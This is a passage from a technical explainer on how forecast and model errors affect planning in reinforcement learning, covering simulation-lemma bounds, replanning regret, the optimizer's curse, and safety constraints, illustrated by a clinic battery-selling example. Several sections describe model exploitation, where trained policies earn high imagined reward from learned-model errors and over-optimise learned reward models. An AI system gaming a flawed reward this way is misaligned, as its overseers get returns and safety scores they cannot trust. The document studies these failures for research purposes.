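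Most of their proof deals with the transitions. They set aside paths that include a very unlikely transition, because such paths contribute little to the expected return. On the remaining paths, they show that the model's probability for the whole path is close to the real one. To estimate a policy's return to within $\varepsilon$, it is enough for $\alpha$ to be of order

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

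where $N$ is the number of states and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return over $T$ steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ under this condition takes a model four times as accurate. If only the rewards were wrong, $\alpha=\varepsilon/T$ would be enough, and halving $\varepsilon$ would take a forecast only twice as accurate.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that researchers now generally use. For a discounted problem with rewards between 0 and 1, any policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most

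$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest sum of absolute differences between the real and modelled next-state probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The formula multiplies the reward error by this horizon and the transition error by roughly half the square of the horizon.

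The square appears because transition errors build up. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves that by step $t$, the predicted distribution over states can be off by $t$ times the one-step error, which adds up over $H$ steps to about $H^2/2$ times that error. Under a fixed policy, a reward error doesn't affect which states come later, so it adds only its own amount at each step.

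*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the lemma to conclude that reward error is less severe than transition error. This is true when the two errors are similar in size, but they can differ greatly. In the clinic example, the whole loss comes from reward error.

The sizes also depend on how easy each part is to learn. In an artificial environment that Timor and colleagues built, the fitted trends imply that ten times as much training data would cut the mean squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the error in the predicted next state by a factor of only 1.3. The reward function there never changed. Electricity prices do change, so ten times as much past price data would not necessarily make tomorrow's price easier to predict.

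Lobel and Parr also found that the standard formula greatly exaggerates the effect of transition errors when the horizon is long. Its usual proof lets the model misplace a further share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than the total. They instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, and obtained

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

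With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_T=0.1$ and no reward error, the standard formula bounds the error at 495, although no return can exceed 100. The new formula bounds it at about 83. If the transitions are right, both formulas reduce to $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, so the new one is no tighter for a planner whose only error is in its price forecast.

Lobel and Parr proved that no smaller bound is possible with only these two error measures, by constructing a pair of MDPs that reaches the bound exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from how designers train the model, not from tighter analysis.

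### Reward and dynamics errors in training in imagination

Timor and colleagues derived a version for policies trained in a learned simulator. It applies to states and actions made up of continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, and to deterministic dynamics. Their Lemma 1 is

$$\big|G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+\frac{\gamma\,m\,L_r}{1-\gamma\,m\,L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right),\qquad m=1+L_\pi.$$

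$\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest one-step error in the reward, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest one-step error in the next state. The $L$ terms are Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly an output can change as its input changes. $L_f$ applies to the next state, $L_r$ to the reward and $L_\pi$ to the policy's action. The factor $m$ is larger when the policy reacts more strongly to a change in state.

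The proof compares the paths that the same policy takes through the real and imagined environments from the same starting state. Each dynamics error pushes the two paths further apart. The policy then takes different actions in the two environments, which can widen the gap. The dynamics term sums the effect of this gap on the rewards, and the reward term adds at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ per step.

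The dynamics term can be very sensitive to the constants. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $L_r=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$. Raising $L_f$ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the lemma's multiplier on the dynamics error from about 42 to about 245, while the multiplier on the reward error stays at 10.

The lemma also requires $\gamma\,m\,L_f<1$, a demanding condition. In a simple battery model, the next charge is the current charge plus whatever the planner adds, so $L_f=1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the condition holds only if the planner changes its charging by less than about 0.11 units for each unit of difference in stored charge. When the dynamics are exactly right, the two paths coincide and the reward term holds without this condition.

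Timor and colleagues tested the lemma on 525 configurations, each combining an environment, a policy and a deliberately inaccurate model. The actual difference in return never exceeded the lemma's limit.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Median ratio | Limit ÷ actual difference at the median | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 150 | 0.0035 | about 286 | 0.9995 |
| Linear–quadratic–Gaussian control | 375 | 0.034 | about 29 | 0.999 |

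The second benchmark is a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The limit was usually far too high, but in a few configurations it was almost exactly right, so dividing every limit by 29 or 286 would not give a safe estimate. On the synthetic benchmark, about two thirds of the ratios were below 0.01, and almost none were between 0.01 and 0.5.

A related test suggests that the worst-case constants cause much of the overshoot. The researchers used the lemma to derive the best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples for a fixed budget. On 30 linear–quadratic–Gaussian problems, the worst-case constants gave a ratio that was too high by a median factor of nearly 2,000. On a separate set of small nonlinear examples, they replaced those constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each error, and the calculated ratio was within about 6 percent of the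 true best ratio at the median. Measuring the sensitivities requires re-evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which the researchers say may be impractical for large systems.

### A planner that sees only part of the future

The results so far compare one imagined MDP with one real MDP over the same period. MPDP, the replanning algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, sees only the next $k$ steps and gets a new forecast at every step. Their Theorem 4.1 limits its regret over a run of $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. When $k$ is a multiple of a number $J$, the theorem reads

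$$\text{Regret}\le T\rho^{k/J}D+2T(\epsilon_0+\delta_0D)+4T\sum_{i=0}^{k/J-1}\rho^{\,i}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\epsilon_{iJ+j}+\delta_{iJ+j}D\big).$$

For other values of $k$, an extra term covers the leftover steps. $\epsilon_\ell$ and $\delta_\ell$ bound the reward and transition errors $\ell$ steps ahead. $\rho$ measures how slowly the effect of a mistake fades. Every $J$ steps, the effect shrinks to at most $\rho$ times its previous size. Zhang and colleagues write $\rho$ as $\gamma$, but it is not a discount factor. $D$ is the "diameter", the average time the fastest plan takes to reach the best state from whichever state is farthest from it.

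The term $T\rho^{k/J}D$ limits the return lost by ignoring everything beyond the window. It remains even when every forecast is exact, but falls exponentially as $k$ grows. If $J=2$, $\rho=0.5$ and $D=10$, a window of 8 steps limits this loss to 0.625 per step, which is not much use when the largest possible reward is 1. A window of 20 steps reduces the limit to about 0.01.

The term $2T(\epsilon_0+\delta_0D)$ covers errors about the current step. It multiplies the transition error $\delta_0$ by $D$, but not the reward error $\epsilon_0$, because a transition error can put the planner in a worse state, and getting back to the best one can take $D$ steps.

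The double sum covers errors about later steps. It is linear in those errors, so doubling them all doubles the sum, but their weights fall exponentially with distance into the future. With $J=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, errors one or two steps ahead have a weight of 1, and errors seven or eight steps ahead have a weight of 1/8. If the reward error is $\epsilon$ one step ahead, $2\epsilon$ two steps ahead and so on, the weighted sum never exceeds $14\epsilon$, however long the window. If the errors instead doubled every two steps, they would cancel out the falling weights, and the sum would keep growing with the window. How far ahead a planner should look depends partly on how fast the errors grow compared with how fast the weights fall.

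The theorem's limit can be higher than the basic result's. If the reward error is $e$ at every distance and the transitions are right, the two error terms in this example approach $18Te$ for a long window, compared with a limit of $2Te$ for a planner with a single forecast of the whole period. The theorem's limit is higher because its proof allows for every new plan going wrong in a new way.

### The assumption that mistakes fade

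The theorem assumes an environment in which any two policies, started in any two states at the same time, lead to distributions over states that overlap by at least some fixed amount after $J$ steps. This limits the effect of bad luck or a bad decision, because the planner has some chance of ending up where it would have been anyway.

Zhang and colleagues give a counter-example to show what can happen otherwise. At step 0, an agent must move to one of two states and then stay there. One of the two, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 at every step after step $k+1$. All other rewards are zero. A forecast of the next $k$ steps shows only zeros, so the agent has to guess and chooses wrongly half the time. Its expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though every forecast was exact.

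The clinic's problem also violates the assumption, since an empty battery stays empty. Making the battery rechargeable would not help, because the assumption covers every pair of policies, including one that always keeps the battery full and one that always keeps it empty, and the states of these two never overlap. The assumption also rules out permanent harm. A problem that violates it can still be easy. With accurate prices for all three hours, the clinic would have no regret, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

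Lu and colleagues obtain a similar weighting without this assumption. They study discounted problems in which the planner knows the rewards and gets a new forecast of transitions every $K$ steps. Discounting makes errors about later steps matter less, even if their effects on the state never fade. Their bound on the lost return has three parts: up to $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$ for steps beyond the forecast, up to $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for forecast errors of average size $\epsilon$, and an amount for any actions the forecast doesn't cover.

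They also prove that the first two parts cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor. The difficult case for the forecast's limited length resembles the one that Zhang and colleagues constructed, where the decisive information lies just beyond the end of the forecast. The difficult case for forecast errors is a choice between a safe action and a risky one that look almost equally good. An exact forecast would show whether the risky action will succeed, but the imperfect one leaves this uncertain.

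### Simulations of the replanning method

Zhang and colleagues tested MPDP on two simulated systems. One was a queue with three servers, whose processing rates were 100, 10 and 1. The arrival rate of jobs fluctuated between 10 and 100. At each step, the planner either sent a waiting job to an idle server or held it. Waiting for the fastest server can be better when traffic is light, but a long queue needs all three servers.

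For each window from 1 to 15 steps, the researchers ran 200 trials with exact forecasts and measured the average regret. With windows of eight steps or more, MPDP did better than both comparison methods, one that always sends a job to the fastest idle server and one that sends it only when the queue exceeds a set threshold. MPDP's regret fell roughly exponentially as the window grew, though not with every added step.

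The researchers then fixed the window at ten steps and added random errors to the forecast arrival rates. When the errors had the same variance at every distance, regret stayed very low up to a variance of about 8, then rose roughly linearly. In another test, the variance started at 1 and grew with distance. At the fastest growth rate, each further step added four times the initial variance, so the variance reached 40 by the tenth step, and average regret roughly doubled.

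This result supports the theorem's prediction that errors about distant steps have less effect, but the errors in the test were fairly small. A variance of 40 means a typical error of about 6.3 in the arrival rate. At a rate of 50, an error of that size changes the probability that the next event is an arrival from 31 percent to about 34 percent. The errors also averaged zero, so the test shows little about forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

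The other system was a charging station with three stands for electric vehicles. The energy price fluctuated between 2 and 18, and the station had to meet each vehicle's demand before it left. The comparison method gave priority to vehicles with the least time to spare. With a window of seven steps or more, MPDP charged mostly when the price was below 8, and its regret fell exponentially as the window grew.

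The charging results include no test with forecast errors, so they show the benefit of looking ahead but not how much return is lost when the price forecast is wrong. In the queue simulation, the errors affected arrivals, which are part of the transitions. Neither simulation therefore tested the theorem's reward-error terms, which matter most for the clinic.

### What can a practitioner do with these bounds?

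A bound can sometimes show that forecast error does not change which policy is best. If one policy leads every other on the preview by more than $2He$, it must also be the best in reality. For the clinic's single sale, the lead must exceed $2e$. Hour three leads hour two by 20 on the preview, so the clinic could be certain of its choice if every price forecast were off by less than 10, but its actual error was 40. A narrow lead on the preview is therefore a reason to check the forecast before acting.

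Bounds on lost return can also help a practitioner decide which forecasts to improve. When the effects of mistakes fade or later rewards count for less, improving the forecast of the next few steps usually lowers the bound more than an equal improvement further ahead. In a long problem, a small transition error deserves more attention than a reward error of the same size.

But the right value of $e$ is often hard to find. It has to cover the largest error in any state, for any action, at any step, whereas forecasters often report an average error. Electricity prices, for example, can jump during an outage, so a value of $e$ that covered every possible jump might be too large to be useful.

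The loss in return depends on where the model's errors fall, not just on their average size. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that must head for the active goal after passing a door. The researchers added noise to a variable that the agent's model uses to identify this goal. In 240 episodes, the agent succeeded 197 times, ended up in a hazard 35 times and ran out of time 8 times. In three of the four failures that the researchers examined closely, the noise led the agent to commit to the wrong goal and walk into the hazard. The model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail.

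A practitioner with records of past previews and realised rewards can measure the loss directly, provided that the planner's actions would not have changed those rewards. The practitioner runs the planner on each old preview, scores its choices with the realised rewards, and compares the result with the best return possible that day. The measured loss applies only to conditions like those in the records, and a year of ordinary days may contain very few price spikes.

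## Which forecast errors does planning make worse?

A bound such as $2He$ depends only on the size of the largest error, but errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. The planner compares plans by their forecast returns, so an error that adds the same amount to every plan cancels out. An error that inflates the forecast for one plan can make the planner choose that plan. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose return is greatly overestimated.

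### Errors that change the ranking

Suppose the clinic's real prices are 20, 30 and 10, as before, but its preview gets one price wrong by only 15. The harm depends on which price is wrong and in which direction. *Disappointment* here means the forecast return of the chosen plan minus its actual return.

| Error in the preview | Preview prices | Clinic sells in | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
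| Hour 1 too high | 35, 30, 10 | hour 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Hour 2 too high | 20, 45, 10 | hour 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Hour 3 too high | 20, 30, 25 | hour 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 2 too low | 20, 15, 10 | hour 1 | 0 | 10 |
| All three too high | 35, 45, 25 | hour 2 | 15 | 0 |

If the forecast overstates the hour-two price, the clinic is disappointed but loses no money, because hour two was the best choice anyway. If the forecast understates that price, the clinic misses a sale at 30 and loses 10. It expects 20 and gets 20, so it isn't disappointed and has no sign of the loss.

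Let $B(\pi)$ be the expected total reward error along the path of policy $\pi$. When the transitions are correct, $B(\pi)=\hat G(\pi)-G(\pi)$. If $B(\pi)$ is the same for every policy, the preview ranks all policies correctly, however large the error is.

Raising all three prices by 15 does not quite meet this condition, because the clinic can also keep its unit of charge. If the backup were worth 35, the clinic should keep it, but the inflated preview would lead it to sell for 30. A constant error can also make plans worse in a problem that may end early, because a policy that keeps the problem going has the error added to its forecast total more times.

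*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats a model's errors as harmful when they reverse the ranking of two policies, so that one beats the other in the model but loses to it in reality. It calls such a model exploitable. The paper proves that an imperfect model almost always contains such a pair when the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as reality does and cases where all policies earn the same. The proof shows that some small change to a policy raises the modelled return and lowers the real one, or the reverse, unless both returns rise fastest in the same direction. Skalse and colleagues had shown the same result for wrong reward functions in 2022.

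Many of these reversals are harmless. Suppose the preview shows prices of 20, 30 and 50 for the three hours, and the only error is that the third price will be 49. A policy that sells in hour one with probability 0.66 and in hour three with probability 0.34 earns 30.2 on the preview but 29.86 in reality, so the preview wrongly ranks it above selling in hour two for 30. But selling in hour three beats both policies at either price, so the planner would choose that. The theorem guarantees that some comparison will be wrong, but it doesn't show that the planner will lose much as a result.

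### The optimizer's curse

A plan can have the highest forecast because it is good or because its forecast is too high. As a result, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, the formal comparison of options by their estimated value.

If ten plans are each worth 100, and their forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, each forecast averages 100 but the highest of the ten averages about 115. The highest forecast is too low only when all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand times. A planner that picks the plan with the highest forecast will therefore get about 15 less than forecast, on average.

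If $F(x)$ is the probability that one error is below $x$, the probability that all $n$ errors are below $x$ is $F(x)^n$. With $f$ as the density of one error, the average of the largest is

$$\int x\,n\,F(x)^{n-1}f(x)\,dx .$$

| Plans compared | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds less disappointment than the one before. Disappointment is also proportional to the size of the forecast errors, so halving the errors would reduce disappointment more for a planner with a hundred plans than cutting its list to ten.

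The curse does not depend on normal or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat G(\hat\pi)-G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat G(\pi^*)-G(\pi^*).$$

The chosen plan $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a forecast as the truly best plan $\pi^*$, and its real return is no higher. Its disappointment, the forecast minus the real return, is therefore at least as large as the forecast error for $\pi^*$. That error averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so the disappointment averages zero or more.

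Choosing the plan with the highest forecast leads to less disappointment when the forecasts share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good and each forecast is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one forecast is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen plan falls short of its forecast by 5 on average. If both forecasts always have the same error, the average shortfall is zero. Plans based on one preview often share errors. A thousand schedules that all sell most of their energy in hour three depend on the same forecast price for that hour, so choosing among them produces much less disappointment than choosing among a thousand plans with independent forecast errors. Choosing by forecast can also favour plans that only appear to pass a forecast safety test.

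### When disappointment becomes lost return

The planner in the ten-plan example has no regret because every plan was worth 100. The disappointment could still matter if someone had budgeted for 115. The planner loses return only if the plans differ in real value and the errors are large enough to give a worse plan the highest forecast.

Smith and Winkler's example with three plans shows how disappointment and regret diverge. The plans' real values are evenly spaced, and each forecast again has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because those in the original paper were too low. The regret figures follow from the same assumptions.

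| Gap between neighbouring plans | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all equal | 8.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 92% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 98% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

As the gap between the plans widens, disappointment falls steadily, while regret rises and then falls. When the plans are almost equal, the planner often picks the wrong one but loses little. When they are far apart, it loses a lot if it picks the wrong one, but it rarely does. In this example, regret is highest when the gap is about as large as a typical error.

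If the forecasts are right on average, average regret cannot exceed average disappointment. In the three-part split of regret from the last section, the error on the best plan then averages zero, the middle part cannot be positive, and the remaining part is the disappointment. The average of a planner's recorded disappointments therefore gives a rough upper limit on its average regret. This limit fails if the forecasts systematically undervalue good plans, as the clinic's did when its hour-two price was too low.

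### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Timor and colleagues' result on random reward errors may seem to contradict the optimizer's curse. They study REINFORCE, a training method that runs a policy many times and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It estimates the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises the expected return fastest. Fresh noise that averages zero leaves the estimate right on average but adds at most

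$$\frac{\sigma^2HW^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to its variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $K$ is the number of imagined runs, and $W$ limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its parameters. Doubling the number of runs halves this term.

A systematic reward error behaves differently. If the estimate's variance from a single run is $v$, its mean squared error after $K$ runs is

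$$\frac{v}{K}+\|\nabla B\|^2,$$

where $\nabla B$ describes how the total reward error $B(\pi)$ changes as the policy changes (with later errors discounted). More runs shrink the first term and leave the second as it was. The second term is zero only if small changes to the policy do not change the total error, which is the local version of the condition for a harmless error.

The two results are consistent because they apply to errors drawn at different times. Suppose a planner tests each of the ten equal plans in 100 imagined runs. If every run has a new error with a standard deviation of 10, each plan's average has an error of about 1, and the expected disappointment falls from 15.4 to about 1.5. If each plan has one fixed error, all 100 runs repeat it, and the expected disappointment stays at 15.4.

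A preview error is usually fixed, meaning it is the same in every imagined run. The clinic's price forecasts might be unbiased over a year, too high as often as too low. But on a day when the preview shows 50 for hour three, every imagined run uses that price, and if it is wrong, extra training only fits the policy more closely to the wrong price.

### Rewards in states that cannot occur

A reward function can be correct for every real state and still lead to a bad plan. Suppose the clinic's battery model lets the charge fall below zero. The reward rule, price times units sold, is correct for every sale the clinic can make, but in the imagined MDP it also assigns reward for selling units that do not exist. With preview prices of 20, 30 and 50, the planner would choose to sell one unit in each of the three hours, for a predicted total of 100. In reality, the clinic would sell its only unit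 in the first hour, for 20.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in Shooter, a simple video game. A ship loses 1 point for each bullet it fires and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. The learned model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of nearby pixels. The patch is too small to show whether a bullet is about to hit, so the model predicts explosions with shapes that never occur in the game.

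The rules of the game don't define a reward for a misshapen explosion. Talvitie's "perfect" reward function checks for the real explosions and gives nothing if it doesn't find them, so it often misses hits in the model's predictions. The planner then counts the penalty for the bullet but not the reward for the hit. This error makes a good action look bad, so the planner may never take the action and discover the mistake.

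Talvitie's solution runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, then trains the reward model to give each flawed image the reward that the real game paid at that moment. If $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the model's state after the same actions, the error in the estimated return over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(z_t,a_t)|\,\big].$$

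This can be small even if every $z_t$ is wrong, as long as the rewards match. The proof requires a deterministic environment and simulated actions that do not depend on the state.

In tests averaged over 50 trials, planning with the flawed model and the perfect reward function failed. With the specially trained reward model and a matching method for training the dynamics, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect model. A forecaster could use this method only on past days, because the real rewards for a future day don't exist yet.

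Newer systems still have this problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes robot policies that train on predicted video, where false images produce biased rewards. Human judges may not correct these errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) compare two imagined routes through a maze, a seven-step route and a three-step route that passes through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the impossible one, and a reward model trained on that answer would raise the reward for the error. *RENEW* suggests asking which route is more realistic.

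### Planners that exploit learned models

*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy gets a high imagined return from errors in its model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) observed it in a controller they trained entirely inside a learned simulator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied a related problem, the over-optimisation of learned reward models. Timor and colleagues summarise that line of work as showing that the gap between the learned reward and the reference reward grows as the policy is optimised harder. The same thing happens in the simple example above when the planner compares a hundred plans instead of ten.

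*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives a clear example from a battle game between two teams of five heroes. Kieto trained a policy only in a learned model of the game, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and tested it in 60 real games per side after each update. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 on its stronger side, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. Kieto had to reset the runs nine times.

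Nothing Kieto measured inside the learned model revealed the collapse. In the slower run, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. Real kills and deaths correlated much more strongly with real wins, at 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The learned model gave too much experience for safe play, and the reward function penalised deaths, so staying out of fights looked better in the model than it was in the game.

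On its training games, the model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers. On the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. After training on games played by the developing policy, it predicted 1.16 times the real number. To measure the effect on play, Kieto froze each version of the model and trained the same starting policy in it for 40 updates, with two random seeds. The starting policy had won 53 percent of real games. Training in the original model did not improve on this, with the resulting policies winning 49.0 percent, while those trained in the corrected model won 58.2 percent.

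This is good evidence that model error reduced real performance, though it comes from one game and one opponent. The game also heavily favours one side. Kieto's policy never won from the other side, and neither did the opponent when it played itself.

Errors can also last because the planner avoids the actions that would expose them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, examined TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and uses a learned value estimate for everything beyond. They compared the estimates with average returns over 100 episodes in four simulated robot tasks:

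| Task | Number of controls | Value estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between the planner and a separate learned policy. The value estimate describes the learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions that produce new data. If the learned policy overvalues an action that the planner never takes, no real result corrects the estimate. These percentages measure disappointment rather than regret, and TD-MPC2 still performs well on some tasks where it overestimates value, partly because planning a few steps ahead makes it less dependent on the estimate.

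A model can be too optimistic before any planner optimises against it, so a gap between imagined and real success does not prove exploitation. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested video models on 240 action sequences from four existing robot policies. The baseline predictions often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. The trend fitted to these predictions gives an imagined success rate of about 9 percent for a policy that always fails, and about 91 percent for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. On this trend line, the bias raises the scores of weak policies most but does not change the ranking. The paper's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

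Separating this kind of bias from exploitation requires measuring the gap for plans that were not optimised in the model, then checking how much larger it is for the plans the optimiser chooses.

Exploitation is harder to correct when the agent learns only from recorded data. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, points out that optimisers select inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. If the data contain no actions like the ones selected, the agent cannot discover the error by trying them. Younger's planner therefore uses a value estimate trained only on actions in the data.

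*PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that exploited their model, learning actions that earned high rewards in it but made little sense in reality. Many still performed well on the real robot, but continued training could lower their real success rate, especially when a policy kept returning to a few highly rewarded imagined states. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little over 30 test episodes of Acrobot, a task where the controller swings up a two-part pendulum. The paper suggests that short look-ahead and replanning at every step probably helped, but it tested for exploitation only on this task.

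## When does a wrong preview become a safety problem?

A wrong reward forecast lowers the planner's return, but it cannot make the planner exceed a safety limit if the limit is a separate constraint and the planner has the right safety costs and transitions. Safety can fail when the designers instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, or when the planner has the wrong safety costs or transitions.

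By definition, the set of permitted policies in a constrained MDP depends on the safety costs, the limit on those costs and the transitions, but not on the reward. A wrong reward preview can therefore change which permitted policy the planner picks, but it cannot add an unsafe policy to the set.

The planner may still do more harm than it would with a correct preview. Suppose the chance of a power cut really is 1 percent, the limit is 0.02, and the clinic's backup is worth 35. At the real prices of 20, 30 and 10, the clinic should keep its charge. A false price of 50 leads it to sell, which raises its safety cost from zero to 0.01. This is within the limit, but the clinic gains nothing from the added risk.

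### The clinic's safety calculation

In the original example, the forecast chance of a power cut was 1 percent and the real chance was 10 percent. Suppose any cut comes after hour three, so a clinic that has sold its battery charge by then has no backup. Let the safety cost be 1 if a cut happens when the battery is empty and zero otherwise. The expected safety cost of selling then equals the chance of a cut.

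The designers could limit this cost to 0.02, or they could subtract a penalty of 1,000 from the reward whenever a cut happens while the battery is empty. The table shows both calculations.

| Plan | Forecast safety cost | Real safety cost | Forecast reward after penalty | Real reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in hour 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | −80 |
| Sell in hour 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 20 | −70 |
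| Sell in hour 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 40 | −90 |
| Keep the charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast puts the chance of harm from selling in hour three at 0.01, within the designers' limit of 0.02, but the real chance is 0.10, five times the limit. If the clinic had known this, it could not have planned a definite sale in any hour. A limit on expected cost controls the average but allows occasional harm, so the clinic could still have sold at random on one day in five, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

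With the penalty included, selling in hour three is forecast to yield 50 − 10 = 40 but actually yields 10 − 100 = −90, while keeping the charge yields zero. The forecast for selling is 130 too high, with 40 of the error coming from the price and 90 from the chance of a cut.

The two designs respond differently when only the price is wrong. If the clinic knows that the chance of a cut is 10 percent, selling carries an expected penalty of 100, so the clinic would keep its charge at a false price of 50 but sell at a false price of 150. Under the separate limit, the clinic could not sell more often than one day in five at any price.

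### How large must a penalty be?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out how large a penalty must be to make every unsafe action look worse than every safe one. They assume a deterministic environment in which an engineer has listed the unsafe states. An agent that enters one stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

Their definition of danger also covers *irrecoverable* states, which are not yet unsafe but lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Their example is a car that has not hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps. The penalty is then large enough if

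$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

The bound on the penalty $C$ comes from comparing the best unsafe path with the worst safe one. The unsafe path earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ per step from then on. The safe path earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if the violation comes within 10 steps and about 1.73 if it can take 100. Later violations need a larger penalty because discounting makes distant harm count for less.

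A reward preview can also make a penalty too small. Under the formula, if the lowest reward is zero, the required penalty grows in proportion to the highest reward. A preview that contains a price ten times higher than the designers expected may need a penalty ten times as large. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates $C$ from the rewards it has observed, so $C$ would not account for a forecast price higher than any of those.

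Thomas and colleagues' guarantee for an agent with an imperfect model requires the model to be *calibrated*, meaning that the set of possible next states it gives for each action always includes the real one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in its set. In the algorithm they tested, they averaged over several models instead, because using the worst case made the agent too cautious and seemed to hinder exploration. This algorithm had fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with, but the guarantee does not cover it.

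### Missing hazards, wrong costs and wrong transitions

A separate limit on safety cost protects against wrong rewards only if that cost includes the hazard and the planner forecasts it correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety failures in learned simulators, distinguishes between leaving a hazard out of the objective and underestimating its cost. A better forecast will help if the clinic's designers count power cuts but misjudge how much electricity patients will need. It will not protect patients from voltage dips that can stop a ventilator if the designers forgot to count those dips.

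The way the designers describe the state can determine whether an error is in the safety cost or in the transitions. If the state records whether the mains supply is on, the clinic's mistake about the chance of a power cut is a transition error. If the state leaves this out, the designers have to include the chance of a cut in the cost of selling, and the same mistake becomes a cost error, though the harm is the same.

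*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) introduced the term *constrained model misspecification* for the case where an agent must respect its constraints in an environment that differs from the one it trained in, as can happen when a machine wears down. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem, that a policy that satisfied its constraints in training may easily violate them in use.

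In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how a wrong preview can become a safety problem, using a simulated car that has to avoid obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. They tested several safety filters, which are programs that replace an action when it looks dangerous. The existing filters had learned their safety estimates inside the world model, so they underestimated how far the car would travel at each step in the slippery zone. As a result, the filters intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle.

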